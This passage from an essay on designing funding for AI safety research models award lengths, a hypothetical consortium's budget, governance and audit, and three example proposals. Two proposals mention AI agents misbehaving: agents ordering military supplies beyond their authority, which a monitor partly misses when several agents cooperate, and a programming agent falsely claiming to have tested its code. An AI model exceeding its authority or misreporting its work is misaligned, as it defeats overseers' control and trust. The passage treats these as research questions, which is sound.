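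A fund for replication and for work critical of sponsors would pay for studies that other calls tend to neglect. ARIA's invitation to attack verified systems is the closest example among the nine programmes. Researchers might learn to exaggerate faults, since a fund for criticism might appear to reward them. Teams should therefore publish their methods before they start and receive the same money whatever they find, though companies will still dislike paying for the fund.

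### Four renewals or one

Staggered multi-year awards start in different years and last long enough for a student to finish most of a degree. Suppose a five-year doctorate depends on twelve-month awards and the team has a 70 per cent chance of winning each renewal. The student's chance of getting all four renewals is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, and the money lasts 2.8 years on average. A three-year award followed by a two-year renewal would need only one renewal, so the student's chance of full funding would rise to 70 per cent.

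This assumes that every team has the same chance of renewal each time. If half the teams had a 90 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent, the average for a single renewal would still be 70 per cent, but about 36 per cent of students would be funded throughout. Annual awards are therefore much less of a problem for strong teams than for weak or new ones.

Short awards also let a sponsor's grudge do more harm, because a critic faces more renewals. If the grudge cuts the critic's chance at each renewal from 70 to 50 per cent, the chance of surviving four renewals falls by three-quarters, from 24 to about 6 per cent. With a single renewal, it falls by less than a third.

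Long awards prevent sponsors from moving their money quickly. With five-year awards and evenly spaced starts, only a fifth of the budget becomes free each year, which would have made ARIA's change of direction much slower. Short awards also suit tests of models that will soon be out of date. UK AISI recommends four to six months for the Alignment Project grants it funds directly, which is long enough for some useful experiments. But these grants mostly help groups that already have the staff, because the planned start is within two weeks of the funding decision, which one applicant pointed out left no time to recruit anybody.

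### A consortium with £30 million a year

The following consortium is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative. A defence ministry and a research council each pay £9 million a year, three charities pay £2 million each, and four AI companies pay £1.5 million each. The total of £30 million a year is slightly more than the Alignment Project awarded in its whole first round. Each company provides only 5 per cent of the money. A new charity acts as the hub.

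| Use of the money | Share | £ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Directed calls | 45% | 13.5 |
| Investigator-initiated research | 20% | 6.0 |
| Replication and critical tests | 10% | 3.0 |
| Computing and access to models | 12% | 3.6 |
| Hub staff and outside reviewers | 7% | 2.1 |
| Reserve for students and lost sponsors | 5% | 1.5 |
| Independent audit | 1% | 0.3 |

An ordinary project costs £300,000 a year, so the directed and investigator-initiated shares together pay for 65 projects at a time. Each award lasts three years. At the end of the second year, outside reviewers decide whether to extend it by two more, which gives a rejected team a year's warning. If 70 per cent get the extension, the average project lasts 4.4 years and the hub can start about 15 a year. Without extensions, it could start about 22 a year, which would leave more room for new ideas but give researchers less security.

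The critical tests are smaller, at £150,000 for twelve months, so the hub can pay for 20 a year. Universities don't have to contribute their own money, which keeps the competition open to poorer ones. The Alignment Project doesn't require a contribution either, since it covers 100 per cent of eligible costs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

The hub starts a third of the projects in each of the first three years, so in the first two years it spends £19.5 million less on research than it receives. This reserve is enough to keep all 65 projects going for a year if every sponsor later leaves. Without it, the sponsors could still cut off projects already under way, as the Pentagon did to Minerva's researchers. A finance ministry would reasonably object to public money sitting in a charity's bank account, since nobody benefits from it in the meantime.

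**Seats and votes.** An agenda board of thirteen people writes the questions once a year. Sponsors have six seats: two for the ministry, one for the research council, one for the charities and two for the companies. Universities choose five academics, and the other two seats go to an independent chair and a representative of the public. Approving a question takes eight votes, so the sponsors need support from at least two other members, and a question that all the other members support still needs a sponsor's vote.

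Panels of outside reviewers choose individual projects, and the board has no say. Sponsors may observe the panels but not score proposals. Officials may tell a panel in writing whether a proposal answers the question in a directed call, and applicants can read those comments. A programme director may also choose two projects a year from those that divided the reviewers, as long as the hub publishes the reasons. This keeps some of the benefit that ARPA-E seems to get from its directors' discretion without letting one person control the whole programme.

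**Publication.** Sponsors see each paper 30 days before it comes out. They may ask the team to remove secret information they supplied, personal data, a company's trade secrets, or instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw. A failure rate never counts as a trade secret. Sponsors can get up to 60 more days to fix a flaw. If they don't reply in time, the team may publish. An outside arbitrator settles any dispute within two weeks.

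**Early termination.** The hub may stop a project for fraud, a serious breach of law or safety, or missed milestones. Stopping a project for missed milestones requires a written warning first and the agreement of outside reviewers. A change in the sponsors' priorities can stop new awards but not existing ones. When a project ends early or fails to get its extension, the reserve funds its students for up to two years. With two students per project and £35,000 a year for each, supporting the students on projects that reviewers decline to extend would cost up to about £620,000 a year.

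No contract could make these protections absolute. A parliament can change the law, and OMB's proposed rule in the United States would let federal agencies end awards on very broad grounds. A hub can't protect a university from conditions that come with its own money, but sponsors who pay a year in advance at least give it time to react.

**Audit.** A national academy appoints the auditor for a single six-year term, so the sponsors can't reward a friendly auditor with reappointment. The auditor reads every rejected proposal, every request to change a paper and every decision to end a project, then publishes the number of each and explains the worst cases. The auditor also reports how many projects tested a sponsor's product and what happened to those teams' next applications.

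Statistics alone would not help the auditor much. To detect a difference of five percentage points between critics' renewal rate and everyone else's with reasonable confidence, the auditor would need about 1,400 decisions in each group. At 15 decisions a year, collecting them would take almost two centuries. The auditor therefore has to read the files and question the people who made the decisions.

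Other designs would measure success differently or keep more of the evidence private. DARPA plans to judge AI Forge partly by whether it creates a "durable public-private partnership". By that measure, losing a company angered by an honest result would count as a failure. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes an expanded US CAISI with guaranteed minimum funding and an exemption from freedom of information law for sensitive commercial information. The guaranteed funding would make the centre harder to punish. The exemption might persuade companies to share more, but an independent auditor would still need to see the exempted information.

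The hub could borrow one of Kraprayoon's ideas to run its critical tests. The memo recommends a fellowship, costing about $40 million a year, that would include early-career researchers who serve fixed terms and award small, fast grants. If one manager refused a critic, the critic could apply to another. In Kraprayoon's version, successful managers could go on to become full programme managers at agencies such as DARPA and NSF, which gives them a reason not to annoy those agencies. The hub should therefore appoint its managers from universities and expect them to return there.

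### Three proposals

The first team wants to build software that stops an AI agent from ordering military supplies beyond the authority its commander has given it. The proposal answers a question in a directed call, and a ministry official explains to the panel how the supply system works. The team wins £900,000 for three years. After eighteen months it finds that the software works well when one agent acts alone but misses a fifth of the unauthorised orders when several agents share a task.

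The ministry reads the paper and removes a description of its network, which it had supplied in confidence. The figure of one in five stays in. Suppose the ministry then decides it needs the software immediately and wants the team to stop studying groups of agents. It can't redirect the award, but it can hire a contractor to finish the simpler version. That would cost more than controlling the project directly, but the academics could keep studying the part that doesn't work.

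A mathematician has a much harder time getting funded. She suspects that no amount of testing can establish how a learning system will behave once it has more power than the people testing it, and she wants three years to prove this under precise assumptions. No directed call covers such a proof, so she applies for investigator-initiated funding as one of 80 applicants. The hub can start four or five of these projects a year.

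Two reviewers give her the top score of five. A third gives her two because he thinks her assumptions rule out every real system, and he may be right. Her average of four is probably too low to be funded on score alone. If the programme director can choose two of six proposals that divided their reviewers and likes them all equally, she has a one-in-three chance. If she applied three years running with the same odds, her chance of being funded at least once would be about 70 per cent, but she might lose interest or find another job first. A larger reserved share would improve her odds but leave less for projects like the supply software.

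If she does win, the design suits her fairly well. The reviewers who consider her extension judge her on her proofs, so her lack of software doesn't count against her. A result showing the limits of a popular kind of test would disappoint several sponsors, but none of them votes on the extension.

The last team wants to measure how often a company's programming agent claims to have tested its code when it hasn't. The company is a sponsor and sells the agent to banks. The team asks for £150,000 from the critical fund, and the company can't review the proposal or nominate reviewers. When it joined the consortium, the company agreed to keep any model under study available until the paper came out and to exempt approved tests from its usual restrictions.

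Suppose the agent makes the false claim in 12 per cent of tasks. The company receives the draft and complains that the tasks were unusual, which might be true. It can publish a reply alongside the paper, and the hub can pay a second team to repeat the test on tasks that the company considers typical. If the rate falls to 2 per cent, the company has a good answer for its customers, but if it stays at 12, they need to know that the problem isn't limited to unusual tasks.

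The company may still leave and withdraw its £1.5 million a year. The savings from the slow start could cover that for thirteen years, or all four companies' contributions for just over three. Running the same test on a system the ministry had bought would be more dangerous, because the savings would cover the ministry's £9 million a year for only about two years. The ministry could also persuade the research council, which answers to the same government, to leave with it.

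The company didn't choose the reviewers who will judge the team's next application. But it can still decline to hire the student who took the measurements, and no consortium rule can prevent that.

A company could also refuse to join on these terms. The hub could then buy access as an ordinary customer out of its £3.6 million, but the company's conditions of use might prohibit the test. IAPS suggests using US CAISI's voluntary agreements with companies as the basis for protocols for emergency access to models. Those protocols would probably not cover a university team with an unwelcome question about a programming agent.
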